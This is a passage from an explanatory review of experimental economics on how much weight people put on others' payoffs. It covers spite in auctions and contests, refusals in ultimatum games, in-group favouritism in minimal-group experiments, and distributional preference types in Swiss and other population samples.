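Bartling and Netzer also measured how much people like winning for its own sake, by letting them spend up to 20 points on winning a contest with no prize. About 30% spent nothing. Those who spent more tended to bid more in all four groups, but the link was statistically significant only for people bidding against the computer. The remaining 1.9 points of overbidding may partly be error, since people often lose nothing by bidding above their value and so don't learn from it.

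If everyone had the same weight, average overbidding of 5.1 points would imply a weight of about −0.13. The 3.2 points that disappeared against the computer would alone imply about −0.07. These weights are small but negative, whereas other Zurich students who divided money had an average weight of about +0.1 when behind. This fits the earlier finding that people are more hostile in games where both sides act.

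An average can also hide large differences between people. In an auction experiment by Erik Kimbrough, described in Live Science's *The Science of Spite Explained*, people either acted as spitefully as they could or showed no spite, and 70% behaved consistently.

In another test, Nishimura, Cason and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, varied what bidders knew. When two bidders knew each other's values, the one with the lower value bid above it about half the time. When values were private, both bid close to their values. A fixed weight predicts overbidding in both cases, so the private-value result counts against it. In one earlier experiment with private values, 58% to 67% of bids exceeded the bidder's value, but in several others people bid their values.

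Nishimura and colleagues explain their results with a weight on the rival's payoff that depends on how the rival behaves. Suppose one bidder values an object at 800 yen and the other at 700. The second can bid 750 to cut the first's gain from 100 yen to 50. But the first can retaliate by bidding 740, so that the second wins the object, pays 740 yen and loses 40. The threat of retaliation limits overbidding. In a rising-price auction, a bidder can see the rival staying in past 700 and retaliate by dropping out at once, so the model predicts less overbidding. People did overbid less often in the rising-price auction. A fixed spite weight predicts no difference between the two auctions with only two bidders.

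### Contests

In most auctions only the winner pays, but in a contest the losers pay too. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, two rivals spend x and y to win a prize, such as a government contract. The first wins with probability x/(x + y), and neither gets their money back.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each rival puts a weight r on the other's payoff. The rivals' chances of winning add up to 1, so the first player's perceived payoff is

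r + (1 − r) × x/(x + y) − x − ry.

The player controls neither the r at the start nor the ry at the end, and so acts like a selfish person competing for a prize worth 1 − r. In equilibrium each player spends (1 − r)/4 and has an average payoff of (1 + r)/4. For a prize of $100, two selfish rivals each spend $25 and gain $25 on average. With weights of −1/2, each spends $37.50 and gains only $12.50 on average. With weights of +1/2, each spends $12.50 and gains $37.50 on average. With weights of −1, each spends $50, so together they spend the full value of the prize.

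Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, proved that this pattern is general. Under a mild condition on how fast costs grow, both rivals spend less and their combined material payoff rises as their common weight rises towards 1, even if their costs differ. Altruism can't backfire here, as it can when two firms choose quantities, because the contest's equilibrium is stable. Milchtaich found the same reason in other games.

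A spiteful player can still earn more than a selfish rival. If one player has a weight of −1/2 and the other is selfish, the spiteful player spends $36 on the $100 prize and the selfish player spends $24. The spiteful player wins 60% of the time and gains $24 on average after spending, while the selfish player gains $16. Two selfish players would each gain $25, so spite costs the spiteful player $1 and the rival $9.

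Spite is hard to measure from spending in such a contest because pleasure in winning also makes the prize worth more. Someone who values winning itself at $50, on top of a $100 prize, spends the same as someone with a weight of −1/2. An experimenter could separate the two motives by doubling the prize. Spite would then raise the effective prize from $150 to $300, but a fixed pleasure in winning would raise it only to $250.

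Kirchkamp and Mill (2019), in *Spite vs. risk*, studied a contest in which the higher bidder wins but both bidders pay the lower bid. It resembles a fight between two animals, where both bear the cost until one gives up. A cautious person gives up sooner, because holding out risks a larger loss, while a spiteful person usually holds out longer to make the winner pay more. With values spread evenly from 0 to 100, a selfish person with a value of 50 bids 19 in equilibrium, and a spiteful person with the same value and a weight of −1/4 bids 30. Spite lowers bids only for people with very high values.

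At the University of Jena, 138 people played this contest and another 106 played a first-price auction. Each bidder stated a bid for values from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. In the contest, people typically bid above the equilibrium for selfish bidders at most values and below it at the highest ones, as spite predicts. Adding spite to the model improved its fit, but adding caution didn't.

Kirchkamp and Mill had also measured each person's spite beforehand, in three ways. People rated statements such as one about deliberately slowing down at a checkout to annoy the person behind. After losing an auction, they could raise their losing bid to make the winner pay more. They could also reduce another person's payoff in a series of allocation choices. People who scored higher on the three measures combined bid more in the contest. But in the first-price auction, the score didn't predict average overbidding,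 and more spiteful people raised their bids less as their values rose, when the prediction was that they would raise them more.

The size of the estimated weight is also hard to believe. The model fitted the contest best when everyone had a weight of −0.66. A person with that weight should be willing to give up 15 points to take 30 from someone with the same payoff. The allocation choices offered this trade, but only 12% of people ever gave up points to reduce the other's payoff. Spite is the model's only explanation for high bids, so the estimate probably includes the effects of other causes.

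Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2007), in *Less fighting than expected*, found that people systematically bid too little in this kind of contest, both with sealed bids and when they had to decide when to give up as the contest went on. People bid too much only when each bidder paid their own bid. Evidence for spite from one experiment of this type is therefore weak, even though its comparison of spite with caution is well designed.

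### Refusing an unfair offer

In the standard ultimatum game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing, so a selfish person accepts any positive amount. Refusing $20 out of $100 costs the responder $20 and the proposer $80, so only someone with a weight below −0.25 would do it. In general, a person with a weight of −s refuses any share below s/(1 + s). In the earlier meta-analysis, the average weight for people who are behind was −0.32, which implies that they would refuse shares below about 24%.

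Two theories explain where this negative weight comes from. In Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, people have it whenever they are behind, whatever the reason. If a, which measures how much a person minds being behind, is 0.25, that person has a weight of −0.2 and refuses any share below 17%, even if a lottery chose the split.

In Levine's 1998 model, each player has a fixed disposition towards others, which may be altruistic or spiteful, and their weight on someone else also depends on that person's disposition. If player i's disposition is dᵢ, the weight that i puts on j is

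(dᵢ + λdⱼ)/(1 + λ),

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much i responds to what j is like. Nobody sees another person's disposition directly, but they can estimate it from behaviour, and a low offer suggests a spiteful proposer.

Suppose λ = 1/2, and a responder with a disposition of 0 concludes from a low offer that the proposer's disposition is −0.6. The responder's weight is then −0.2, so they refuse any share below 17%, as the inequality-averse person does. But if a lottery chooses the split and the average person's disposition is 0, the responder has no reason to think badly of the other player and accepts.

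In Levine's model, the same person can also be generous to a stranger and harsh to a greedy one, like the altruistic students in Zurich who punished unkind players.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, asked whether Kantian concern, where people consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do, could also lead to refusals. They proved that in their model, only people who mind being behind refuse positive offers, and all of them refuse some. Kantian concern makes these people refuse more, but does not lead anyone else to refuse.

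The simplest version of their model has no aversion to risk. A person who is offered a share y of the money accepts if

(1 − κ)y ≥ a(1 − 2y),

where κ measures Kantian concern. The left side is the value of the money, and the right side is the displeasure of being behind. The person therefore refuses any share below a/(1 − κ + 2a). If a = 0, this is zero for any κ below 1. If a = 0.25, the limit is 17% with κ = 0 and 25% with κ = 1/2.

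Kantian concern raises the limit because it makes the person's actual payoff count for less. Refusing a low offer doesn't change the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do, as long as they would offer at least as much as they demand. A person with strong Kantian concern also avoids making offers they would refuse themselves, because if everyone did that, both players would end up with nothing.

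This amplifying effect depends on how the formula is written. In it, Kantian concern reduces the weight on money but not the weight on the displeasure of being behind. If it reduced both by the same proportion, κ would cancel out and the limit would stay at 17%. Other studies have found that people who score higher on measures of morality refuse more offers, which fits the formula but could have other causes.

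The claim that spite is necessary also needs qualifying, because Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe use "spite" for any dislike of being behind, which includes inequality aversion as well as ill will. They represent Levine's theory by a fixed negative weight on the other player's payoff, although in the theory that weight depends on the other player's disposition, and they leave out reciprocity. They therefore show that Kantian concern can't replace a negative weight, but they don't show that the weight is negative before the proposer acts.

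They then applied the model to 96 of the participants in the Tilburg experiment and found three types. The estimates assume that each extra point matters less than the one before, so the weights in the table apply to how much people value the money rather than to the money itself.

| Share of people | Weight when behind | Weight when ahead | κ | Predicted gift to a stranger | Refuses shares below |
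|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | −0.15 | +0.42 | 0.26 | 38% | 1.4% |
| 33% | +0.03 | −0.09 | 0.22 | 10% | accepts everything |
| 38% | −0.26 | −0.27 | 0.19 | nothing | 3.1% |

Two types of people therefore refuse some offers: those who would give a stranger more than a third of the money, and those who would give nothing. Similarly, in an experiment by Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues, people who gave either half or nothing were the most likely to demand a large share. Refusals alone can't distinguish generous people who dislike being treated badly from people who wish others ill, but a second game in which they divide money freely can.

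The predicted limits are far too low, however. On average, people in the study by Brañas-Garza and colleagues refused shares below about 33%, which takes a weight of −0.5. Few people refused in the Tilburg games, even when they had little to lose. Turning down 15 points when the proposer would get 85 left both players with 10, so the responder lost 5 points and the proposer lost 75. A weight of −0.07 is enough to make this worthwhile, but 81% of people accepted. Refusals may have been rarer in these games because people chose between two fixed splits and decided for both roles.

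Refusals may also depend on who makes the offer. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, simulated a population in which prejudiced players treat each other better than they treat everyone else. Spiteful players offer 10% and demand 50%, so without prejudice they never reach a deal with each other. Prejudiced players raise their offers to each other and lower their demands. When both shift by 20 percentage points, spiteful players who share the prejudice offer and accept 30% among themselves but still refuse low offers from outsiders. Spite then suddenly becomes common in the population. The model contains no data on how real people treat outsiders.

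## Group identity experiments

People in real groups have a shared past. Neighbouring villages may have quarrelled over land for generations, and colleagues may owe each other favours. When people treat their own group better, it is hard to tell whether they do so because of the group itself or because of that past. Psychologists therefore began to create groups with no past.

Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, trace this work to a summer camp in the 1950s. Researchers took boys from similar backgrounds, split them into two teams and separated boys who already knew each other. After several days of team building and rivalry, each team was prejudiced against the other. The rivalry could have caused the prejudice, so in 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel ran experiments without it. In experiments of this kind, people learn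 only that they belong to one of two groups, for example because they preferred Paul Klee's paintings to Wassily Kandinsky's. They then divide money between two strangers, one from each group. People favoured their own group even when this reduced the total that the two groups received, according to FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, a teaching text on reproducible research.

A group is minimal if it meets four conditions: assignment is random or trivial, members never interact, they stay anonymous, and their choices don't affect their own earnings. Dunham (2018) argues in *Mere Membership* that favouritism in such groups can't come from anything people have learned about the groups. Economists usually have to break the fourth condition, because they can measure the weight a player puts on others' costs only if helping or harming someone costs the player money.

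### Putting a number on the bias

*Group Identity and Social Preferences* (Chen and Li, 2009) reports the best-known experiment of this type. Chen and Li recruited 566 people, mostly students at the University of Michigan, and analysed the choices of 562. The main version had 240 participants and four stages.

1. Participants looked at five pairs of paintings and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Their choices put them in the Klee group or the Kandinsky group.
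2. Members of each group had ten minutes to discuss online who had painted two more pictures. Each correct answer earned a participant $1.
3. Participants divided money between two other people, in five rounds.
4. Participants played seven to ten two-person games, from a set of 24. They stated what they would do if the other player was from their own group (an insider) and if the other player was from the other group (an outsider).

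Another 134 people played the games without any groups, as a control.

In the third stage, participants dividing money between an insider and an outsider gave the insider more. The difference was 32% to 38% of the total, which on a $2 division is roughly $1.35 for the insider and $0.65 for the outsider.

For the games, Chen and Li assume that a person with payoff x, paired with someone whose payoff is y, maximises (1 − w)x + wy. The share w depends on who is ahead, and a group term multiplies it:

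- w = 0.323 × (1 + 0.467 × I) when ahead,
- w = −0.112 × (1 − 0.931 × I) when behind,

where I is 1 for an insider and 0 for an outsider. The weight r is w/(1 − w).

| Other player | w when ahead | Weight when ahead | w when behind | Weight when behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.474 | +0.90 | −0.008 | −0.01 |
| No groups | 0.427 | +0.75 | −0.049 | −0.05 |
| Outsider | 0.323 | +0.48 | −0.112 | −0.10 |

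Chen and Li report that people show 47% more charity and 93% less envy towards insiders. These are percentage changes in w, and they make the change in envy look larger than the change in charity. In terms of r, the gap between insiders and outsiders is 0.42 when a player is ahead and only 0.09 when behind.

Weights of 0.90 and 0.48 would raise the price of anarchy in the earlier game with two cliques from 2 to 2.29.

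In the individual games, too, people treated insiders better than outsiders. When people could either keep 800 tokens and leave the other player nothing, or take 400 each, 44% chose the equal split with an insider, 36% when there were no groups and 23% with an outsider. People were also 19 percentage points more likely to reward an insider than an outsider for a kind move, and 13 points less likely to punish an insider for an unkind one. They chose the option with the larger total payoff 66% of the time with insiders, 61% when there were no groups and 52% with outsiders.

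Dividing people into groups seems to have lowered earnings with outsiders more than it raised them with insiders. Average expected earnings were 513 tokens per game with an insider, 503 in the control, which had no groups, and 484 with an outsider. Only the drop with outsiders is statistically significant relative to the control. The control is an imperfect baseline, though, because its members skipped the three stages before the games.

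Chen and Li also tested which parts of the procedure mattered. Assigning people to groups at random instead of by taste in paintings made no significant difference in any of the 24 games. Removing the online chat changed behaviour in only one game, although people who had chatted felt more attached to their group, by about one point on a ten-point scale. Participants still showed a bias in a version without the chat or the third stage. A group label alone therefore seems to be enough to produce a bias, but two of these variants had only 32 participants each, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

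### Groupy and not groupy people

In the main version, only 39% of participants treated insiders and outsiders differently. The average weights combine their choices with those of people who ignored the groups.

In *Groupy and Not Groupy Behavior* (2018), Kranton, Pease and colleagues studied this difference between people directly. At Duke University, 141 people made 26 choices between pairs of allocations, first with a random partner and no groups. They then made the same choices with insiders and outsiders in two settings. In one, the groups reflected tastes in poetry and pictures, and in the other they were Democrats and Republicans. Independents joined the party they leaned towards.

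Kranton and colleagues estimated four types of preference from participants' choices: selfish, inequity-averse, total-income maximising and dominance-seeking. Dominance-seekers give up money to get further ahead of the other player or less far behind. The researchers called participants "groupy" if their type with insiders differed from their type with outsiders.

| Test for being "not groupy" | Share who pass |
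|---|---|
| Same type with insiders and outsiders in the taste groups | 61% |
| Same type in the political groups as well | 40% |
| Same type in the choices without groups as well | 34% |

In the taste groups, 26% of people clearly changed type, and for another 13% the result was unclear. A person whose weight on outsiders falls slightly may still be the same type, so the shares of people who kept their type overstate how many are completely impartial.

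The amounts of money follow the same pattern. In the taste groups, people gave insiders an average of 6.4 points more per choice than they gave outsiders, out of a possible 69. The median was only 1.6, and a few people who gave insiders about 30 to 55 points more pulled the average up.

People who favoured their own group in one setting tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.63 between favouritism in the taste groups and in the political groups. In the taste groups, Democrats favoured insiders by 8.1 points, while independents who leaned Democratic and had the same political opinions favoured them by only 1.4. Democrats and these independents seem to differ in how readily they join a side.

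The share of people who are groupy depends on who takes part. Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, repeated the taste-group experiment online, with a looser standard for classifying people. Of the 1,102 people they could classify, 121 (11%) were groupy. Independents were again the least likely to be groupy.

These findings make the average weights a poor guide to individuals. If 61% of Chen and Li's participants made no distinction between insiders and outsiders, the gap of 0.42 between the weights when ahead comes entirely from the other 39%, whose gap must average about 1.1. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating requires a weight of 1/2, a person with the average weights would cooperate with a cooperative insider and defect against a cooperative outsider, but most people would make the same choice with both.

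### Favouring insiders or harming outsiders

A person can favour insiders without wishing outsiders harm. In the model in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, favouritism requires only that r_out is lower than r_in, while harming outsiders at a cost requires a negative r_out. Chen and Li's participants put a positive weight on outsiders when they were ahead, so most of the bias they measured was weaker generosity towards outsiders.

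People do act enviously towards outsiders when it costs them nothing. Chen and Li reused a task from Charness and Rabin in which a player gets 400 either way and decides whether to let the other player have 750. When the other player was an outsider, 45% refused to let them have it, compared with 33% when there were no groups and 30% when the other player was an insider.

An experimenter needs a treatment without groups to tell whether a bias comes from extra kindness to insiders or less kindness to outsiders. In *An experiment on individual ‘parochial altruism’ revealing no connection between individual ‘altruism’ and parochialism*, 62 people played without groups and 48 played in groups. In a public-goods game, people contributed 26% of their money without groups, 40% with insiders and 26% with outsiders, so the bias came entirely from extra kindness to insiders. In a trust game, people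 sent 40% without groups, 49% to insiders and 34% to outsiders, which suggests both. With so few participants, none of these differences is significant at the usual 5% level.

In another design, people can put tokens into an account that benefits only their own group, or into one that benefits their group equally and also takes money from outsiders. Helping their group costs the same either way, so a person with r_out = 0 would be indifferent between the accounts, and only someone with a negative r_out would consistently choose the harmful one. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* adds an option to help the other group. People who had this option became less inclined to do harm.

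A minority seems willing to pay to harm outsiders. In Kranton and colleagues' experiment, 5% of people were dominance-seekers when there were no groups, rising to 16% with outsiders in the taste groups and 21% with outsiders in the political groups. In the online experiment, only 4% were dominance-seekers with outsiders and 2% with insiders.

The bias may also be weaker in games about costs, like those in the traffic theorems. Pechar and Kranton describe three experiments in which people discriminated less when handing out something bad than when handing out something good. In other experiments, this happened only under some conditions or not at all.

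### Groups in strategic games

A common identity could help people reach the better of several equilibria. Chen and Chen (2011), in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, tested this with a game in which two people each choose an effort from 110 to 170. Each person receives the lower of the two efforts in tokens and pays 0.75 tokens per unit of their own effort. Each earns 42.5 tokens if both choose 170 and 27.5 if both choose 110.

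Any pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium, because working harder than the other player costs money and achieves nothing, and working less loses more than it saves. Altruism can change which equilibrium people reach, but it doesn't remove any of them.

An extra unit of effort always costs a player 0.75 tokens, and it earns both players one token if the partner is working harder. A selfish player should therefore make the extra effort if the chance that the partner is working harder is above 75%. For a player who puts weight r on the partner's payoff, the chance has to be above 0.75/(1 + r), which is 50% when r = 1/2. Chen and Chen show that r = 1/2 is the tipping point. If players gradually adjust to each other, effort should rise towards 170 when r is higher and fall towards 110 when it is lower.

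In one experiment, 216 people played 50 rounds, with a new random partner each round. Some drew a coloured card that put them in a group. Others drew a card and then discussed paintings online with their group. People without groups chose an average effort of about 139.

| How the groups formed | Average effort with insiders | Average effort with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured card only | 148 | 150 |
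| Coloured card and online chat | 163 | 139 |

The card alone had no significant effect. After the chat, insiders worked much harder when they played each other, and all three of those sessions moved towards the maximum. Outsiders did no worse than people without groups.

Attempts to replicate this result have had mixed success. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 economics experiments, including this one, with 168 people in Singapore. Insiders' effort was only about 5 units higher than outsiders', which was not significant. One difference was that the experimenters in Michigan had read the instructions aloud, so that everyone knew what everyone else had heard, while those in Singapore had not. Later sessions at two Singapore universities varied whether experimenters read the instructions aloud. When all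 the data were pooled, insiders' effort was 18 units higher than outsiders' with reading aloud and 7 units higher without it, and the smaller difference was not significant. At one of the two universities, however, reading aloud made little difference.

Prisoner's dilemma experiments also suggest that a group label alone has little effect on strategic play. Chen and Li describe experiments by Gary Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini in which people in nearly minimal groups cooperated with insiders and outsiders at about the same rate. Membership changed what people did only when the researchers made the groups more prominent. Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman found that belonging to a team wasn't enough to make people contribute to a public good, but solving problems together helped.

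Members of real groups have stronger ties. Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier found that Swiss Army soldiers cooperated more with members of their own platoon. The army assigns soldiers to platoons at random, so they hadn't chosen comrades like themselves, although they had trained together. In Papua New Guinea, Helen Bernhard and colleagues let people punish someone who had shared money unfairly. Participants were more protective of victims from their own group and more lenient towards offenders from it.

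Status can matter too. In Vietnamese villages, Tomomi Tanaka and colleagues found that the Khmer, a poor minority, strongly favoured their own group. The Vietnamese majority and the richer Chinese minority did not favour their own groups over the Khmer, but did favour them over each other. Groups of the same kind also vary a lot. In *Preferences, trust, and performance in youth business groups*, people chose altruistically more often with fellow members than with outsiders, and spite was rare, but the share of altruists differed greatly between business groups.

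### Do the weights change, or only the expectations?

People may treat insiders better because they care more about them or because they expect them to cooperate. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* compares these two explanations. If expectations explain the bias, r_in and r_out could be equal, and the gap Chen and Li measured would not show that people care more about insiders.

Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari compared two versions of the prisoner's dilemma. When both players chose at the same time, people cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders. When people chose first and believed that the other player would respond to their choice, the difference disappeared. Yamagishi and Kiyonari conclude that people favour insiders because they expect favours to circulate within the group, and no longer rely on this when the other player can repay them directly.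 But the result doesn't rule out that people give more weight to insiders' costs. A first mover who expects to be repaid has a selfish reason to cooperate with anyone, which could hide the difference in weights.

Brent Simpson told second movers that the first mover had cooperated, and they were more likely to cooperate in return with an insider than with an outsider. Giving more weight to insiders' costs can explain this difference, but expectations about the first mover's choice can't, because the second movers already knew it.

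Chen and Li's participants also favoured insiders when the other player had no move to make. But people might still be repaying favours they expect from their group in general. Veronika Grimm and colleagues found evidence of this among members of five university departments. How much people gave to each department reflected how they expected its members to treat them, and these expectations were correct.

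*Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014), by Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu, gives the best overall comparison by combining the results of many experiments. People cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by 0.32 of a standard deviation. This difference is modest. A randomly chosen decision about an insider would be more generous than one about an outsider about 59% of the time. The gap was 0.19 in games such as dictator games, where the other person does nothing, and 0.42 in strategic games, where both players' choices matter. It was also larger when both players knew which groups they belonged to than when only one did. Expectations about what the other player will do therefore seem to account for a large part of the bias in strategic games, but some bias remains without them.

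The effort game also suggests that group identity changes what people expect of others. With the weights Chen and Li measured, a player should make the extra effort if the chance that the partner is working harder is above 56% when the partner is an insider, 58% when there are no groups and 63% when the partner is an outsider. The drop from 58% to 56% is unlikely to raise average effort by 24 units unless people also expect insiders to work harder. Across the Michigan and Singapore sessions, the weight on insiders that best fitted people's choices was about 1.2 when experimenters read the instructions aloud and 0.5 when they didn't. Hearing the instructions read aloud is unlikely to make people care more about their group, but it could make them more confident that the others understand the game.

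People may also follow a norm about how to treat their group. Pechar and Kranton reviewed 84 minimal-group experiments and scored how consistently different factors increased favouritism towards insiders. The most consistent were reminders of norms and anything that strengthened people's identification with their group. Thinking about loyalty or competition increased the favouritism, and thinking about equality reduced it. Most participants were students, and most samples were white, middle-class and Western.

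If such norms govern the choices, the weights should change with the situation. Francesco Guala and Antonio Filippin found that the bias in minimal groups can depend on the exact set of payoffs on offer, which is hard to explain with fixed weights r_in and r_out.

People could also favour insiders because they think the experimenter expects it. Chen and Li tested this by having some participants face only insiders or only outsiders, so that they couldn't compare the two. Behaviour did not change significantly. Kranton and colleagues add that many participants ignored the groups and some paid to harm outsiders, so if participants were trying to please the researchers, they disagreed about how.

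## Population samples and behaviour outside the laboratory

Most measurements so far of the weight people give to others' costs come from students, who are younger and better educated than most people. The students were also usually dividing small sums. Their weights might not hold for a whole population, or for decisions about wages and taxes.

### Three types in Switzerland

Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, gave twelve allocation tasks to 1,731 adults who broadly represent French- and German-speaking Switzerland. 348 took part only in 2017, 916 only in 2020, and 467 in both years. In each task, a person chose among seven ways to divide points with an anonymous stranger, and the middle option always gave each of them 750 points. Each person was paid for one randomly drawn choice, at 40 points per franc.

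The equal split helped the stranger in some tasks and hurt the stranger in others. Someone who chose 750 points each over 850 for themselves and 550 for the stranger gave up 100 points to give the stranger 200 more. This choice implies a weight of at least 0.5 on the stranger's points when ahead. Someone who chose 750 each over 850 for themselves and 950 for the stranger gave up 100 points to take 200 away from the stranger, which implies a weight of −0.5 or lower when behind.

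Bruhin and colleagues had found types of student by assuming a formula for people's preferences. Fehr and colleagues instead grouped people by their raw choices, treating each person's twelve choices as a point in twelve-dimensional space. Their method starts with a single group centred on the average of everyone's choices. Anyone further than a set distance from every centre starts a new group, and everyone else joins the group with the nearest centre. Each centre then moves to the average of its members, and the steps repeat until nobody changes group.

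A shorter permitted distance produces more groups. Fehr and colleagues chose three groups because adding the second and the third each brought people much closer to their group's centre, while adding a fourth made little difference.

| Type | Both years: 2017 | Both years: 2020 | 2017 only | 2020 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse | 48% | 45% | 54% | 46% |
| Altruistic | 42% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
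| Mainly selfish | 10% | 16% | 17% | 24% |

Altruists and inequality-averse people both paid to help a stranger who had less. Inequality-averse people also paid to hurt a stranger who had more, but altruists did not.

Fehr and colleagues call this distribution stable, and the order of the types is the same in every column. But among the people who took part twice, the selfish share rose from 10% to 16%. The shares also don't show how many people kept their type, since moves between types in opposite directions could cancel out.

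### Predicting other choices

To test the types, Fehr and colleagues estimated a and b from the twelve tasks and used the estimates to predict choices in new tasks, where the middle option was no longer an equal split. In one, the options ran from 600 points each to 900 for the chooser and 300 for the stranger. In another, they ran from 300 for the chooser and 900 for the stranger to 600 each. A strongly inequality-averse person should choose 600 each in both, although this pays the chooser the least in the first task and the most in the second.

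| Estimates of a and b | Choices predicted exactly, 2017 | Choices predicted exactly, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everybody | 64–65% | 49–51% |
| One pair for each of the three types | 72–73% | 67% |
| A separate pair for each person | 70% | 68% |

Random guessing would be right 14% of the time. Knowing a person's type therefore helps predict their choices, but knowing their individual weights as well adds almost nothing. Bruhin and colleagues found the same with trust games.

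A general-purpose machine-learning method predicted only 28% to 33% of the new choices. The comparison is weak because the method was trained on tasks in which the equal split was always in the middle. Even the model with one pair of values for everybody did considerably better, so the comparison supports the formula more than it supports the three types.

The new tasks still involved dividing points with a stranger who does nothing. In the Tilburg games, where both players acted, the weights predicted choices only about six percentage points better than self-interest did. The Swiss predictions therefore don't show that the types can predict what people do at work or in an election.

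### Students and everyone else

Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024), in *The Missing Type*, gave the same twelve tasks to 65 students in Zurich and compared them with the 815 people in the 2017 samples. About 51% of the population sample were inequality-averse, 34% altruistic and 15% selfish. Among the students, 41% were altruistic and 55% selfish, and the inequality-averse type did not appear.

Youth explains part of the difference. Other things equal, a was about 0.75 higher for a 70-year-old than for a 20-year-old. A single survey can't show whether people become more envious with age or whether the generations differ. Income had no significant effect.

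Epper and colleagues also compared the students with people aged 18 to 25 in the population sample. The average a was 0.43 in the population sample, which gives a weight of −0.30 when behind, and about −0.20 among the students, which gives a weight of +0.25. The students' average b was 0.26, which gives a weight of 0.36 when ahead.

The other young people had an average b of 1.04, which is above Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1 and so has no equivalent weight. Some people may simply like an exactly equal split, and all twelve tasks offered one.

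Studies in other countries also find more inequality aversion outside universities. Fehr and Charness collect results from a test designed by the economist Rudolf Kerschbamer, in which people repeatedly choose between an equal split and an unequal one. The population samples come from Denmark, the United States and a German panel that took the test twice.

| Type | Five student samples | Four population samples |
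|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Envious or spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% |
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |

The exact shares depend on the method. In Denmark, Kerschbamer's test classed 23% of people as inequality-averse and 20% as selfish, while the grouping method, applied to another Danish sample, gave 37% and 33%. But the difference between students and everyone else is large with both methods. Experiments with students therefore probably understate how many people put a negative weight on the payoffs of those who have more.

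### Earned money and lucky money

In the Swiss tasks, neither person had done anything to deserve more than the other. Outside the laboratory, people often believe that someone earned their income or was just lucky, and this belief can change how much weight they give that person's payoff. Fehr and Charness cite a study by Cabeza that varied how deserving the other person was. People were more generous to a more deserving person when they were ahead, and less envious when they were behind.

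The largest study of merit and luck, by Almås and colleagues, covered about 65,800 people in 60 countries. Each decided whether to redistribute money between two workers, one with $6 and the other with nothing. In one version a lottery had decided who got the money, and in another the more productive worker had earned it. In a third, a lottery had again decided, but each dollar given to the poorer worker cost the richer one two dollars.

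Almås and colleagues measured the inequality people left between workers on a scale from 0, an equal split, to 100, where one worker gets everything. Inequality was 26 points higher on average when the richer worker had earned the money than when luck had decided, which made the gap between the workers about $1.50 wider. Making redistribution expensive raised inequality by only 5 points.

In Canada, Australia and Portugal, people accepted 50 to 60 points more inequality when it came from merit rather than luck. The difference was almost zero in India and China, probably because people there already accepted a lot of inequality due to luck.

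These choices don't measure r, because the people deciding had no money of their own at stake, and a selfish person can be fair with other people's money. Fehr and Charness describe a study that tested this by first sorting people into selfish, altruistic and inequality-averse types. The selfish type stayed selfish whether or not the other person had earned anything, while 70% of altruists and 60% of inequality-averse people took merit into account. The rest of these two groups always split the money equally.

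### Pay cuts and unequal pay

Employers change wages for many reasons at once, so it is hard to learn much from an ordinary pay cut. Cohn and colleagues, whose experiment Fehr and Charness describe, hired people in pairs to sell promotional cards for nightclubs over two weekends. Everyone earned €12 an hour on the first weekend. On the second, the firm cut pay to €9 for both workers in a pair, for one of them or for neither.

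When both workers' pay was cut, their performance fell by 15% compared with pairs whose pay was not cut. When only one worker's pay was cut, that worker's performance fell by 34% and the other's did not change. The job was a one-off, so slacking could not win back the lost pay.

In a month-long experiment, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani put Indian manufacturing workers into units of three, some with equal pay and others with unequal pay. Workers whose two colleagues earned about 5% more than they did produced 22% less than workers in equal-pay units who had the same wage and similar initial productivity. Unequal pay had no such effect in tasks where workers could easily see who was more productive, so they seem to have accepted differences that reflected merit.

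In laboratory experiments by Gächter and Thöni, as in the field, workers who were paid less than a colleague reduced their effort, while those who were paid more did not increase it.

The weight involved is harder to identify. A nightclub worker who slacks hurts the firm but doesn't change a colleague's hourly wage, so a negative weight on the colleague's pay would not, by itself, reduce effort. Workers who feel unfairly treated may put a lower weight on the firm's payoff. Inequality aversion can also explain the result, because in Fehr and Schmidt's formula a person who is behind counts their own payoff 1 + a times, so the cost of effort matters more relative to any goodwill towards the firm.

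Neither explanation accounts for all of the results from India, where both underpaid and overpaid workers came to work less often and gave up about 9% of their earnings by doing so. A dislike of earning less than others can't explain why underpaid workers stayed at home, because doing so put them further behind.

Field and laboratory results match less closely for generosity. In laboratory gift-exchange experiments, workers respond to higher wages with more effort. But when Kube, Maréchal and Puppe advertised a job with a projected wage of €15 an hour, paying €20 did not raise output, while paying €10 lowered it by about 20%. Fehr and Charness suggest that a generous wage in the laboratory leaves the worker with more money than a particular person, the employer, and that workers then return some of it by working harder. A worker in a real firm rarely earns more than the employer.

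### Reputation and being watched

Long-term employees who work less after a pay cut may be hoping to get the cut reversed, as a selfish person would. The experiments with short jobs remove that motive, but most jobs last longer.

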